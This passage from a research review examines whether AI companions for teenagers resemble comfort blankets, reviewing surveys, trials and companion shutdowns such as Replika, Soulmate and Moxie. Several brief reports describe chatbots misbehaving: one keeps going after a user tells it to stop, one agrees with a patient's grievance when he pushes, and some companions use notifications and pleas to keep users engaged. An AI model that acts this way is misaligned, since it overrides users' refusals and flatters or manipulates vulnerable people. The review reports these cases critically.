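Winnicott believed that a baby can make use of the blanket only while her care is good enough for her to keep a comforting image of it in her mind. If that care fails for long enough, the blanket becomes meaningless too. So his theory offers little support for the idea that a companion could stand in for people for a boy who has nobody.

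### How many children have a comfort object, and how many keep it

Not all children form these attachments, although Winnicott considered them universal. In *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, Fortuna, Baor and colleagues (2014) asked Israeli mothers of 1,122 pairs of twins, aged about three, whether each child had an object that was hard to part with and went almost everywhere. A third of the children had one at some point. Earlier studies had found rates of up to 60% in Western countries and much lower rates in cultures where small children spend their days and nights close to their mothers.

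Researchers can use twins to separate the influence of genes from that of a shared home, because identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. When one identical twin had a comfort object, the other did too in 87% of cases, compared with 69% for fraternal twins of the same sex. Fortuna and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 48% of the variation between children and the shared environment for another 48%.

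They suspected that long separations from parents were part of that environment. Of the children in half-day care, 27.3% had a comfort object, compared with 35.6% of those in full-day care. But hours in day care explained only 2.2% of the shared environment's effect, so most of what matters at home is still unknown.

Comfort objects also seem to help children explore, which is part of what Bowlby expected of a secure base. Fortuna and colleagues describe experiments in which small children who had their own blanket explored an unfamiliar playroom for as long as children whose mother was present.

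Many children keep their objects longer than the theory suggests. Erkolahti and Nyström (2009), in *The prevalence of transitional object use in adolescence*, cite a study of children aged 9 to 13 in which about half had become attached to an object in infancy. About half of those, or roughly a quarter of all the children, still had it at nine. In their own survey of 992 Finnish pupils with an average age of 14.5, 29% had a special object they slept with or took on trips (37% of the girls and 18% of the boys). They also cite a figure of 22% for a group aged about 17.

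These numbers don't show a steady decline between the ages of 9 and 17, but they come from different populations and different questions. The Finnish question was also broad. Half the boys who answered yes named things such as books, pens or hard toys, and a lucky pen isn't necessarily a source of comfort. Still, it seems that many children give up their object before age nine, while a substantial minority keep something well into their teens.

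Imaginary friends might be a closer precedent, since they talk. Aura, a company that sells online-safety software to families, has called AI "the new imaginary friend", according to Axios' *AI companions*. Unlike a chatbot, though, an imaginary friend says only what the child makes up, so it falls silent as soon as she loses interest.

### Whether keeping one is a sign of distress

If teenagers who still have a comfort object were doing badly, that would be a reason to worry about companions that last. The evidence is mixed. Erkolahti and Nyström gave their pupils a questionnaire on depression, scored from 0 to 2. Those with an object averaged 0.36 and the others 0.33, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer on three questions about sadness, where those with an object averaged 0.20 and the others 0.12, and it came mainly from the girls.

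Erkolahti, Nyström and colleagues (2016), in *Transitional object use in adolescence*, later found that the pupils with comfort objects also had more aches and pains and poorer emotional health. They were analysing the same 992 pupils again, so this doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

In *Childhood vs. adolescence transitional object attachment, and its relation to mental health*, Bachar, Canetti and colleagues (1998) studied 871 adolescents. Those who remembered having a comfort object in childhood reported better bonds with their mothers, while those who had one in adolescence had more psychiatric symptoms and lower well-being. *Brain activity to transitional objects in patients with borderline personality disorder* cites studies linking such objects to that disorder in adults, mostly hospital patients, who are a poor guide to teenagers in general. The study of 9- to 13-year-olds,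 however, found no significant differences in behaviour between children with and without an object.

None of this shows that keeping a blanket makes anyone unhappy. A sad girl may need it more, as Winnicott would have predicted, in which case taking it away wouldn't make her less sad. At most, a teenager's continuing need for a comfort object is a reason to ask how she is. Similarly, surveys of lonely children who turn to chatbots can't show that the chatbots made them lonely.

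*Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation* (Ko, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested directly whether comfort objects help people manage emotions. It compared 30 students who were attached to an object with 15 who were not, all aged 18 to 22 and at a university in Taiwan. The two groups scored much the same on a questionnaire about managing emotions. Their hearts and breathing also reacted similarly when they had ten minutes to answer university entrance questions and then five minutes to relax.

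The 30 students with objects had brought them. Ko and colleagues randomly chose half of these students to touch their object while they relaxed, and told the rest not to touch theirs. The researchers measured how much the time between heartbeats varied, since this variation tends to fall under stress. After the test, the variation rose by about 15 points among the students who could touch their object and by about 4 points among those who couldn't.

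That result is weaker than it looks. The students allowed to touch their objects already had heartbeats that varied more, by about 10 points, before the test began. Each group had only 15 people, and 40 of the 45 students were women. Being told not to touch a treasured object a few inches away might be stressful, so the ban may have slowed one group's recovery more than touching helped the other's. Students who didn't want to bring in their object couldn't take part in this comparison, although they may be the ones most attached to theirs.

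In the experiment, young adults with comfort objects showed no sign of being worse at handling their emotions, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group this small. If the objects help through touch, the finding also doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can't be held.

### The seven qualities and a chatbot

A companion shares some qualities with a comfort blanket. *The smartphone as a “significant other”* points out that phones suit the role of comfort objects because their owners can control them, customise them and carry them everywhere, and much of this applies to a companion on a phone. But the American Institute for Boys and Men (2025) says that companions' core design goal is "attachment rather than efficiency", and blankets aren't designed with that goal.

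| Winnicott's quality | How an AI companion compares |
|---|---|
| The child assumes rights over the object, within limits | Partly similar. The user can name it, shape it and open it at any hour, but a company owns it and sets the rules. |
| The child cuddles it, loves it and mauls it | Partly similar. A user can confide in it or insult it, but can't hold it. |
| It must never change unless the child changes it | Different. The company can alter its character or memory overnight. |
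| It must survive love, hate and aggression | Partly similar. Insults do it no damage, but it may act hurt, and the service can close. |
| It must seem to have warmth or life of its own | Similar, and much stronger. It produces replies whether or not the user imagines anything. |
| For the child, it comes from neither outside nor inside | Mostly different. A teenager can know that a company made it, though she may have invented its persona. |
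| It gradually loses meaning, without being forgotten or mourned | Uncertain. It can remember her, send messages and ask her to stay. |

The largest difference between a comfort object and an AI companion is that the companion answers. *Friston, Free Energy, and Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy* notes that a child can safely hug a soft toy, hate it, throw it away, get it back and forgive it, and so rehearse many of the episodes of a human relationship. The child has to imagine the toy's part in each episode, and as she grows, she can use the same imagination in games, stories and friendships. A companion gives its own responses, so she has less to imagine, and the conversation stays interesting even when she contributes nothing.

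Whether an AI companion starts contact matters just as much. A girl who is losing interest in a teddy bear can forget about it, but if a companion keeps sending her notifications, she has to decide to stay away.

A company that changes a companion also breaks the continuity that Winnicott thought essential. In *Understanding the Subjective Well-Being of 10-and-11-year Old Foster Children in Wales*, a girl called Alice describes the blanket she has had since birth as her most important thing. She has never washed it because its scent reminds her of home. Alice can choose to keep her blanket as it is, but a user can't stop the company from updating her companion.

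Comparing companions to comfort objects doesn't rule out reminding young users that a companion is a machine. Winnicott thought adults should never make a baby say whether her blanket's powers are real, but a blanket, unlike a chatbot, makes no claims about itself. He was much less tolerant of adults who press others to share their illusions, and a company whose chatbot tells a thirteen-year-old it loves her is doing something of that kind. She can know that her companion is software and still enjoy playing with it, as Angus enjoyed his visits from a rabbit he had given away.

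### Analysts who think a chatbot can still serve

Some psychoanalytic writers accept these differences but think a chatbot can serve some of the same purposes as a comfort object. Schimmenti and Costanzo (2026), in *Between echo and presence*, suggest that chatbots may act as "provisional companions" with which people can reflect on themselves, play and rehearse ways of relating to others. They also warn that users may become dependent on chatbots, and that chatbots may reinforce feelings users haven't worked through.

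The most detailed case comes from a therapist, Qiao, in *The Inner Negotiator*. A patient called M, who had suffered severe early trauma, wrote ChatGPT long instructions to speak slowly, help him name shifts in his feelings, and question his impulses. He used it most when Qiao was on holiday, and brought back notes from these conversations. When he asked for help with a second email to someone who hadn't replied to his first, the chatbot suggested that he was anxious and might want to wait.

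When M spoke unclearly, the chatbot misheard him and responded with confident sympathy to something he hadn't said, which left him feeling "hollowed out". Qiao considers this disillusionment useful, much as a baby benefits from discovering that its mother isn't perfect. Over time, M's use fell considerably, though no one had asked him to cut down. Qiao had expected him to need the chatbot permanently, but he learned to steady himself and now turns to it mainly when something upsets him.

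Another of Qiao's patients, N, talked to a chatbot constantly and used it to confirm that Qiao was failing him, and it agreed if he pushed. For him, it had become "a hall of mirrors". Qiao attributes the difference to M's ability to step back and watch himself using the chatbot. M could even ask it whether he was using it to avoid something. Qiao believes this ability came from years of intensive therapy, which N hadn't had.

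M is the closest example here of a person outgrowing a chatbot as a child outgrows a blanket, but he is one patient, and he was in frequent therapy throughout, which may explain most of the change. Qiao, who uses AI enthusiastically, admits to possibly being too optimistic about him. The article also doesn't present either patient as a teenager.

Other writers set similar conditions. Ezra and Mishali, who focus more on thinking than on companionship, argue that AI develops people's abilities only when they turn its output into thoughts of their own, and that its design tempts them to skip that work. *Latency, Containment, and Paced Intelligence*, an essay published by the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA), argues that people need time with an unfinished feeling before they can make sense of it, and that an instant, fluent answer can cut this time short. It also suggests that a system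 that is always available may concentrate in one place what people used to find in many. That would be the opposite of the spreading out by which, in Winnicott's account, a blanket loses its meaning.

Ezra and Mishali's condition, like Qiao's, depends mainly on the user, which is a problem when the user is thirteen. A user who can notice that she is using a companion to avoid her friends is already well on the way to needing it less, but one who can't is more likely to end up like N. Designers have more control over pace and flattery. They could make a companion wait longer before offering an interpretation, and give a straight answer when a user asks whether she is talking to it too much.

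### A companion that a young person can put down

The history of comfort objects gives better support to a companion that is easy to drop than to one that withdraws comfort on a schedule or stages a farewell. A companion that is easy to drop would stay silent until the user opened it. It wouldn't reproach a girl who had been away for a month or greet her with a list of what she had missed, and if she came back on a bad night, it would be much as she remembered it. There is little support for withdrawing comfort on a schedule, because a loss of softness isn't why children outgrow their blankets. There is also little for a staged farewell, such as the happy departures that Knox and colleagues propose, because a blanket never leaves and its owner seldom has an ending to mourn.

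This applies more to comfort than to coaching. Coaching is closer to what a parent or tutor does, and it can still fade as a girl improves.

Being easy to drop may not be enough, however. A toddler can leave her blanket in her bag at nursery while she plays, so it rarely takes time from the things that will replace it. But a boy who talks to a companion for four hours a night has little time left to widen his interests, even if it never sends him a notification.

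## Whether companions build young people's social lives or displace them

Designing a companion to fade makes sense only if a young person gets some lasting benefit from the time spent with it. A shy fourteen-year-old who talks to one for a year might become more willing to invite a classmate round, in which case the companion has helped him somewhat as a tutor would. But he might instead stop inviting anyone, and then it would have been better to keep him away from it. Studies of under-18s don't yet show which outcome is more likely. Studies of adults use stronger methods, and most find small effects or none.

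### What teenagers write about their companions

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, a study led from Drexel University, examined 318 posts on Reddit's Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many of the posts describe how comfort turned into dependence. The teenagers started talking to a character because they were lonely or sad, came back daily as they grew attached, and later noticed what they had given up. One poster reported 89 hours of screen time in a week, and another had stopped answering the friend who introduced them to the app.

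In 24 of the posts, teenagers described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, but in 18 they had started using the chatbot less after making friends, finding a partner or turning to other priorities. One saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend. These teenagers came to need their companion less, much as children come to need a comfort blanket less, although nobody had designed it for that.

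The posts can't show how common either path is, because the researchers found them by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". A girl who rehearsed an invitation with a companion, went to the party and thought no more about it would have had no reason to write such a post. Some of these teenagers were also already isolated when they first opened the app, so no one knows what their social lives would have been like without it.

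Namvarpour and colleagues drew their 3,930 posts from many more forums, using a similar search. Their filter gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. In a test on 1,000 posts, the language model used to identify teenagers' posts was correct for 95% of those it selected, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers. Of the final posts, 1,730 discussed harms such as guilt, lost study time or too much screen time, and 1,553 discussed always-available emotional support. A post could count towards both totals, so some writers may have found their companion both helpful and harmful.

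In the same posts, some users describe companions helping them. Besides the poster who practised telling a crush, one used a role-play scene to describe panic that was hard to explain directly, and another worked out what they wanted from a relationship. But a chatbot can be a bad partner to practise with. When one poster told a chatbot to stop, it replied that it would continue. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that teenagers who rehearse intimacy in this way could learn that a refusal is negotiable.

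### Which young people treat AI as a friend

Vorac, Schmidtova and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of self-selected posts by surveying whole classes. In *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI*, they analysed questionnaires that 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17 filled in at school. They sorted the pupils into three groups by their self-esteem at home, at school and among their peers.

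| What pupils reported | High self-esteem | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having talked to AI as a friend | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| Believing that AI can replace friends | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Finding it easier to confide in AI than in a person | 7% | 11% | 20% |
| Having used AI to practise talking to a romantic partner | 16% | 19% | 25% |

Pupils with low self-esteem were more likely both to treat AI as a substitute for people and to use it to practise interacting with them. Even in this group, more than three-quarters did not agree that AI can replace friends. The high and low self-esteem groups differed most in how valued they felt at home (median scores of 3.83 and 2.50 out of 4) and least in how valued they felt among peers (2.83 and 2.33). Some pupils with low self-esteem may be missing a sympathetic parent more than a friend. But the researchers questioned everyone only once, so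 they can't tell whether low self-esteem or chatbot use came first.

The December 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in who is attracted to companions. Children aged 11 to 15 read one conversation with a warm, relational chatbot and one with a plain chatbot. Among the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% chose the relational chatbot and 14% the plain one. Among their parents, the figures were 53% and 29%. The children who preferred the relational chatbot scored 6.4 points higher for anxiety than those who preferred the plain one, on a scale where ten points is one standard deviation. Their parents also rated their family relationships 5.3 points lower. Symptoms of depression did not differ reliably between the two groups. The children didn't use either chatbot, so the experiment can't show how a warm companion would affect their friendships.

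### Following adults over time

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users aged 18 to 90 and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The first link was modest, with each additional standard deviation of intensity associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person. The results were similar for using chatbots as company (0.14) and for confiding in them (0.15).

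The researchers interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace people. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Adults who already saw few people may have talked to chatbots more. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them.

Zhang and colleagues found that intensive use at the start did not predict lower well-being a year later, once they accounted for later use. Lower well-being was linked to still using chatbots intensively at that point. About a quarter of the people who returned for the follow-up had stopped altogether. These findings are mildly encouraging for supporters of fading, but they don't show that cutting down helps, because people may have stopped after their lives improved for other reasons.

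Other correlations among adults are more favourable to companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness at the next survey. It also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but the statistical model they needed did not work. The results may therefore reflect a tendency for anxious students to find chatbots more supportive.

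People can form bonds with a chatbot within weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and had 110 of them talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, these users began to see the new chatbot in a similar way to their own companion. People used to having a companion may therefore soon treat a plainer chatbot as one. But the study measured the bond and signs of dependence, not time with people, so it doesn't show whether such bonds add to users' social lives or displace them.

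### Randomly assigning adults to chatbots

Random assignment addresses differences in who chooses to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran with 981 adults. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. OpenAI's paper on the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use as the main outcomes.

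Adults randomly assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on it. Because the assignment was random, the conversation topics probably caused these differences. The results also suggest that loneliness and dependence don't always rise and fall together, so a designer who reduces one may not reduce the other.

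In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. This result is more alarming but has weaker support, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have had more reason to talk. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether adults would have been better off without one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared daily chats with Replika to daily word games over three weeks. De Freitas reports that, among 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with people. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, so it rules out large harms and benefits better than small ones. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games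 had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another new student chosen at random. Others talked to Sam, a chatbot built to give the kind of support that relationship research recommends. The rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

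Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), and talking to Sam, the chatbot, worked no better than writing in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%. Of these trials, this one probably has the participants closest in age to teenagers. New students are unusual, though, because they live among hundreds of others who are also looking for friends. A boy whose classmates have ignored him since he was eleven can't count on finding someone as willing to text with him.

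However, Vorac and colleagues cite experimental evidence that confiding in AI can briefly reduce strong negative feelings. A companion could help a student through a bad evening but leave her just as lonely after two weeks.

### What happened when adults gave up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American adults to stop using AI assistants. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half stopped for 14 days and the other half for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

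| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI, in standard deviations | Clearly larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | Yes |
| Seeing people in person | 0.18 higher | Yes |
| Feeling supported by others | 0.10 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 higher | No |
| Time spent socialising | 0.13 higher | No, though the gap grew day by day |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | 0.16 lower | Yes |

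These effects are small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. Mood and general well-being didn't change reliably. Participants rated their own loneliness and knew they had given up AI, so some may have reported an improvement because they expected one. Before the last survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but an adjustment can't fully replace the missing answers.

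The trial matters here because its participants mostly didn't use AI for company. Of the participants, 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations. During the break, some asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues instead. They had apparently been turning to AI for small requests that used to bring people together.

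If the same is true of teenagers, a tool-like chatbot could also displace people. A boy who asks a chatbot about fractions doesn't ask his older sister, and may miss the conversation that would have followed. Removing the chatbot's persona and claims of friendship, or gradually reducing its emotional support, wouldn't prevent this, but designing it to sometimes suggest that he ask his sister might.

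Loneliness also fell most among people with the oldest ChatGPT accounts, while hours of daily use made no difference. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. If so, limiting daily minutes with a companion might do little once a young person is used to asking it first.

### Whether practice with a chatbot carries over to people

The trials so far tested chatbots that keep people company or do their tasks. A chatbot built to teach one social skill might do better. Noora, a program from Stanford, presents a statement someone might make in conversation, and the user practises replying with empathy. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, Koegel, Ponder and their colleagues randomly assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 either to start using Noora at once or to wait.

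The team tested everyone with a person as well as with Noora, the AI coach. Before and after the four weeks of practice, each participant had a Zoom call in which a team member made statements that invited empathy. The Noora group's scores rose by an average of 38%, while the waiting group's hardly changed, according to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism*.

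This is direct evidence that practice with a chatbot can improve what someone says to a person. But the call used the same kind of prompt as the program, so the skill only transferred to a similar situation. A conversation in a school canteen is harder, since nobody signals that the next remark calls for sympathy. Thirty people of such varied ages are also too few to show how well Noora works for teenagers in particular. And replying empathetically to a researcher doesn't show that participants went on to form friendships.

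Noora is quite unlike a companion and doesn't hold open-ended conversations. It uses opening statements that people checked in advance, and its language model has more freedom only when responding to the user's reply (Stanford University, 2025). Koegel told PsyPost that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement" (*Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*). Noora's success supports the coaching half of the case for fading companions, but it supports the case for a tool-like chatbot at least as strongly, because nobody in the trial needed a relationship with Noora to learn.

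Research on robots suggests the same. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes a trial with 73 autistic children. Those who had a form of behavioural therapy with a small robot improved more in social communication than those who had the therapy alone or standard care. The robot was added to a programme with human therapists, so we can infer little from the result about a child alone with a chatbot.

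Young people who improve in practice sessions may not improve outside them. In *Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations*, university students who had practised with a chatbot showed more joy in their faces and more happiness in their voices during mock interviews. The researchers caution that this does not show the students had become better at communicating or would do better in a real interview. Similarly, a company that counts how many apologies a girl has rehearsed with its companion can't conclude from the count that she has become better at apologising to people.

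The trials with Noora and the robot both involved autistic participants, and socially anxious teenagers may need something different. An autistic girl may want to learn which reply people expect, while a socially anxious girl may already know what to say but be too frightened to say it. Practising with a chatbot could calm her enough to try it with a classmate, or it could become another way to put off trying. To find out which, the companion would have to prompt her to talk to the classmate fairly soon.

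### What a decisive trial with under-18s would need

Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a companion, since they could hardly justify giving companions to lonely children to see whether the children got lonelier. They could randomly assign the teenagers to four groups. The first would keep an ordinary companion, the second would get a companion whose coaching fades, the third would get a tool-like chatbot that coaches the same way, and the fourth would take a break from chatbots. Comparing the first two groups would test fading. Comparing the second and third would show whether a relationship adds anything to the coaching, which is the main dispute between people who want companions to fade and people who would allow minors only tools.

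The researchers would have to measure time with friends and family both before and after the trial, or they would face the same uncertainty as Zhang and colleagues. They would also need to test how teenagers do without the companion, for example by having each one talk with an unfamiliar teenager while both phones are in another room. Friends and teachers could report changes that a teenager might miss or exaggerate. Two weeks would be too short, but a school year would give friendships time to form, and another test some months later would show whether any skills had faded.

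The trial would have to be large. If the true effect were 0.10 standard deviations, as it was for loneliness in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, a simple comparison would need about 1,570 teenagers per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect twice as large would take about 390 per group. Testing whether the effect differs between lonely teenagers and the rest would take even more participants, but the average effect alone could hide harm to isolated teenagers if the companion helped sociable ones.

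Researchers would also have to record whether participants switched to other chatbots, and have people ready to help any who became distressed. Consent would be a harder problem, because a trial would normally need a parent's permission, and teenagers who hide their chatbot use from their parents would be the least likely to take part.

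## What happens when a companion is taken away, fades or is given up

A teenager may be hurt when her companion becomes less available, even if it has helped her make friends. Most of what researchers know about losing a companion comes from adults who used companions that a company changed or shut down, often with little warning. Endings that are planned or chosen by the user might hurt less, but there is less evidence on them.

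### Endings that companies impose

In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play without warning users. The companions still answered, but users called them "cold" or "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*, by Rachel Poonsiriwong and two colleagues at the MIT Media Lab. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts about this change with posts about OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but the Replika posts expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. People who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show this sadness and these signs, and to want the old version back. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a pet more than their companion.

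The companion app Soulmate closed with about a week's notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recounts a study of 58 of its users, many of whom described the closure as a death and tried to recreate their companion on another service. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) explains that how they coped depended on what they thought they had lost. Some saw the companion as a personality that could move to another app, while others thought it belonged to Soulmate and had died with it.

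Do and colleagues also identified 30 such changes between February 2023 and May 2026. To compare 19 of them, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify whether each post or comment expressed anxiety, loneliness or other distress. They then estimated how much these expressions jumped at each change, allowing for earlier trends and for what was happening in unrelated forums.

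After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds of suicidal expression by 11.5%. If 2 posts in 100 had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal expression is also uncertain enough to be compatible with no rise at all. The differences between kinds of change were larger:

| Feature of the change | How the reaction differed from changes without that feature |
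|---|---|
| It removed or restricted something the relationship relied on | Immediately afterwards, the odds of suicidal expression were a further 46% higher, and the odds of loneliness a further 35% higher |
| The company offered no practical help | Immediately afterwards, the odds of loneliness were a further 49% higher |
| The company gave no adequate notice | No clear immediate difference; signs of depression may have grown more over the next two weeks |
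| It directly affected children or other vulnerable users | No clear difference |

Only 8 of the 30 cases included practical help from the company, such as copies of old conversations, temporary access to the previous version, a farewell conversation or mental-health support. Nineteen changes are a small sample for separating the effects of four features, and companies that help their users may differ in other ways. The result for vulnerable users isn't reassuring, because the researchers measured whole forums, where adults' posts could hide a strong reaction among teenagers.

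Under legal and regulatory pressure, Character.AI restricted access for under-18s after a few weeks of shrinking time limits. This ought to be the most informative case, but it is unclear how most teenagers took the loss or whether the shrinking limits made it easier. Poonsiriwong and colleagues thought the ban was needed, but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". They don't give those users' ages, and they found little discussion of safety measures for minors in the forums they studied.

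### How Moxie's maker told children

Moxie was a $799 talking robot that taught children aged five to ten skills such as taking turns and managing their feelings. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported that in December 2024 its maker, Embodied, ran out of money and told customers the robots would probably stop working within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* offered parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown to their children, but no staff to answer questions afterwards. The company described its warning as "a courtesy" because its terms allowed it to stop the service without notice.

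In *RIP Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) conclude that the lack of a structured farewell left parents with the emotional and technical work. The robot's replies could make that work harder. Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* describes a video in which an adult owner asked Moxie whether to keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". A six-year-old could easily have taken this as a promise.

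Moxie kept working for weeks rather than stopping within days. According to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Embodied's servers ran until 30 January 2025, and OpenMoxie then let families run the robot without them if they had installed an update in time, which Embodied had earlier told families was impossible. The extra weeks were good news for many children, but some had already said a tearful goodbye to a robot that kept talking, then stopped, and later may have come back.

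Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Want You to Die*, consider OpenMoxie an inadequate remedy because it was technically difficult and came with little notice or support. They also cite a four-year study of 19 families who owned a robot that helped children learn to read. Eighteen families kept the robot after the child had outgrown it, and continued to charge and display it at home.

### Why some losses are harder to get over

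Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked why the same update devastates one user and only annoys another. They collected 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums, of which 307,717 still had text. In a random sample of 500 posts, they found 50 about the end or serious disruption of a relationship with an AI companion. They then used an OpenAI model to search the whole collection for similar posts, and it picked out 86,551.

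That number is an unreliable estimate of how often people write about endings. The model flagged 28% of the full collection, twice the share it flagged in the sample, and even in the sample it flagged more posts than the researchers did. The error matters less for the main findings, which come from reading about 800 posts by hand. The researchers grouped these posts by theme and kept sampling until two rounds in a row added nothing new. This method can identify patterns in how people describe a loss, but it can't establish how common those patterns are or what causes them.

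Grief was usually most intense among users who named their companion, referred to it as "she" or "he", and called it a partner or soulmate. Users who referred to their companion as "it" mostly complained of poor service. Describing a companion in human terms may deepen attachment, but people who are already attached may also be more likely to describe it that way.

Uncertainty about whether the companion was gone seemed to prolong the distress. Many users thought of the companion as separate from the app, so when the companion changed, they believed the company had trapped the real one behind new restrictions. They tried to rescue it by pasting old conversations into other services. One user knew that each copy would "glitch, and die again" but couldn't stop making them. People who believed the companion had gone for good were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on.

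The researchers compare this with ambiguous loss, the family therapist Pauline Boss's term for losing someone who is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. A companion that fades without explanation could cause the same uncertainty. If it became a little less forthcoming every week, a young user might spend months trying to get it to act as it used to.

### Endings that users choose

Fewer posts described endings that users had chosen. Those users asked for less help, made fewer attempts to restore the companion, and were more likely to write about the relationship as finished. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this is because the users knew who had ended the relationship and that it was over.

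One user had worked with a different, non-romantic chatbot to draw up rules for leaving their companion, including sending no last message and creating no replacement character. The user wrote that the most important thing was not to stay alone with the problem. Another user felt both grateful and sad when they left a companion that had helped them realise they were transgender. They left because they now wanted to live that life offline.

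Choosing to leave doesn't prevent grief. The paper opens with a married user who deleted an app because it was taking over his thoughts and then felt "empty" and "broken". People who decide to leave may also have been better prepared to manage without a companion, or had more support, than people who lost theirs in an update. So letting a fourteen-year-old delete her companion herself wouldn't necessarily leave her as settled as the adults who chose to delete theirs.

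### A companion with a life cycle

From these patterns and from research on grief and motivation, Poonsiriwong and colleagues derived four principles for designing endings:

- Make the ending explicit, and let users start it themselves.
- Leave room for mourning as well as for new activities, since people who cope well with grief tend to move back and forth between the two.
- Present role-play as practice for real conversations, with a visible way out and time to reflect afterwards.
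- Direct users towards people, for example by helping them write to a friend they haven't spoken to for a while.

The mock-ups show the companion as a cloud that forms and eventually disperses, so that users expect an ending from the start. When a shy user contacts a friend, the app congratulates her and invites her to think about finishing with the companion. On another screen, the companion itself suggests ending and tells her that the things she practised "leave with you, not with me". A shared farewell then acknowledges that the companion mattered to her, though it was never real.

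Nobody has tested these designs on users, and the researchers offer them as material for discussion. The nearest support for announcing an end in advance comes from *No Time to Say Goodbye*, an experiment that Do and colleagues describe. People warned before an immersive AI interaction ended felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. But the experiment tested a warning before a single interaction ended, which is very different from telling a thirteen-year-old on her first day with a companion that it will be gone by summer.

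The invitation to finish also comes at an awkward moment. If a girl tells the app that she sat with someone new at lunch and it responds by proposing a goodbye, she may keep her next piece of good news to herself. The proposal could be worse coming from the companion itself, because some users in the Reddit posts described a change in their companion's behaviour as a break-up that it had chosen. Knox and colleagues favour endings, but they expect that users who have bonded with a companion might "object vehemently" to an ending built into the product.

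### When mentors leave

Mentoring offers a human comparison, since a mentor is an adult volunteer who befriends a young person for a limited time. *The Test of Time* (Grossman and Rhodes, 2002) used a trial by Big Brothers Big Sisters, an American mentoring charity, that randomly assigned 1,138 young people aged 10 to 16 either to be eligible for a mentor or to wait. The researchers interviewed them at the start and 18 months later. By then, 378 had been given a mentor, and 40% of those relationships had ended.

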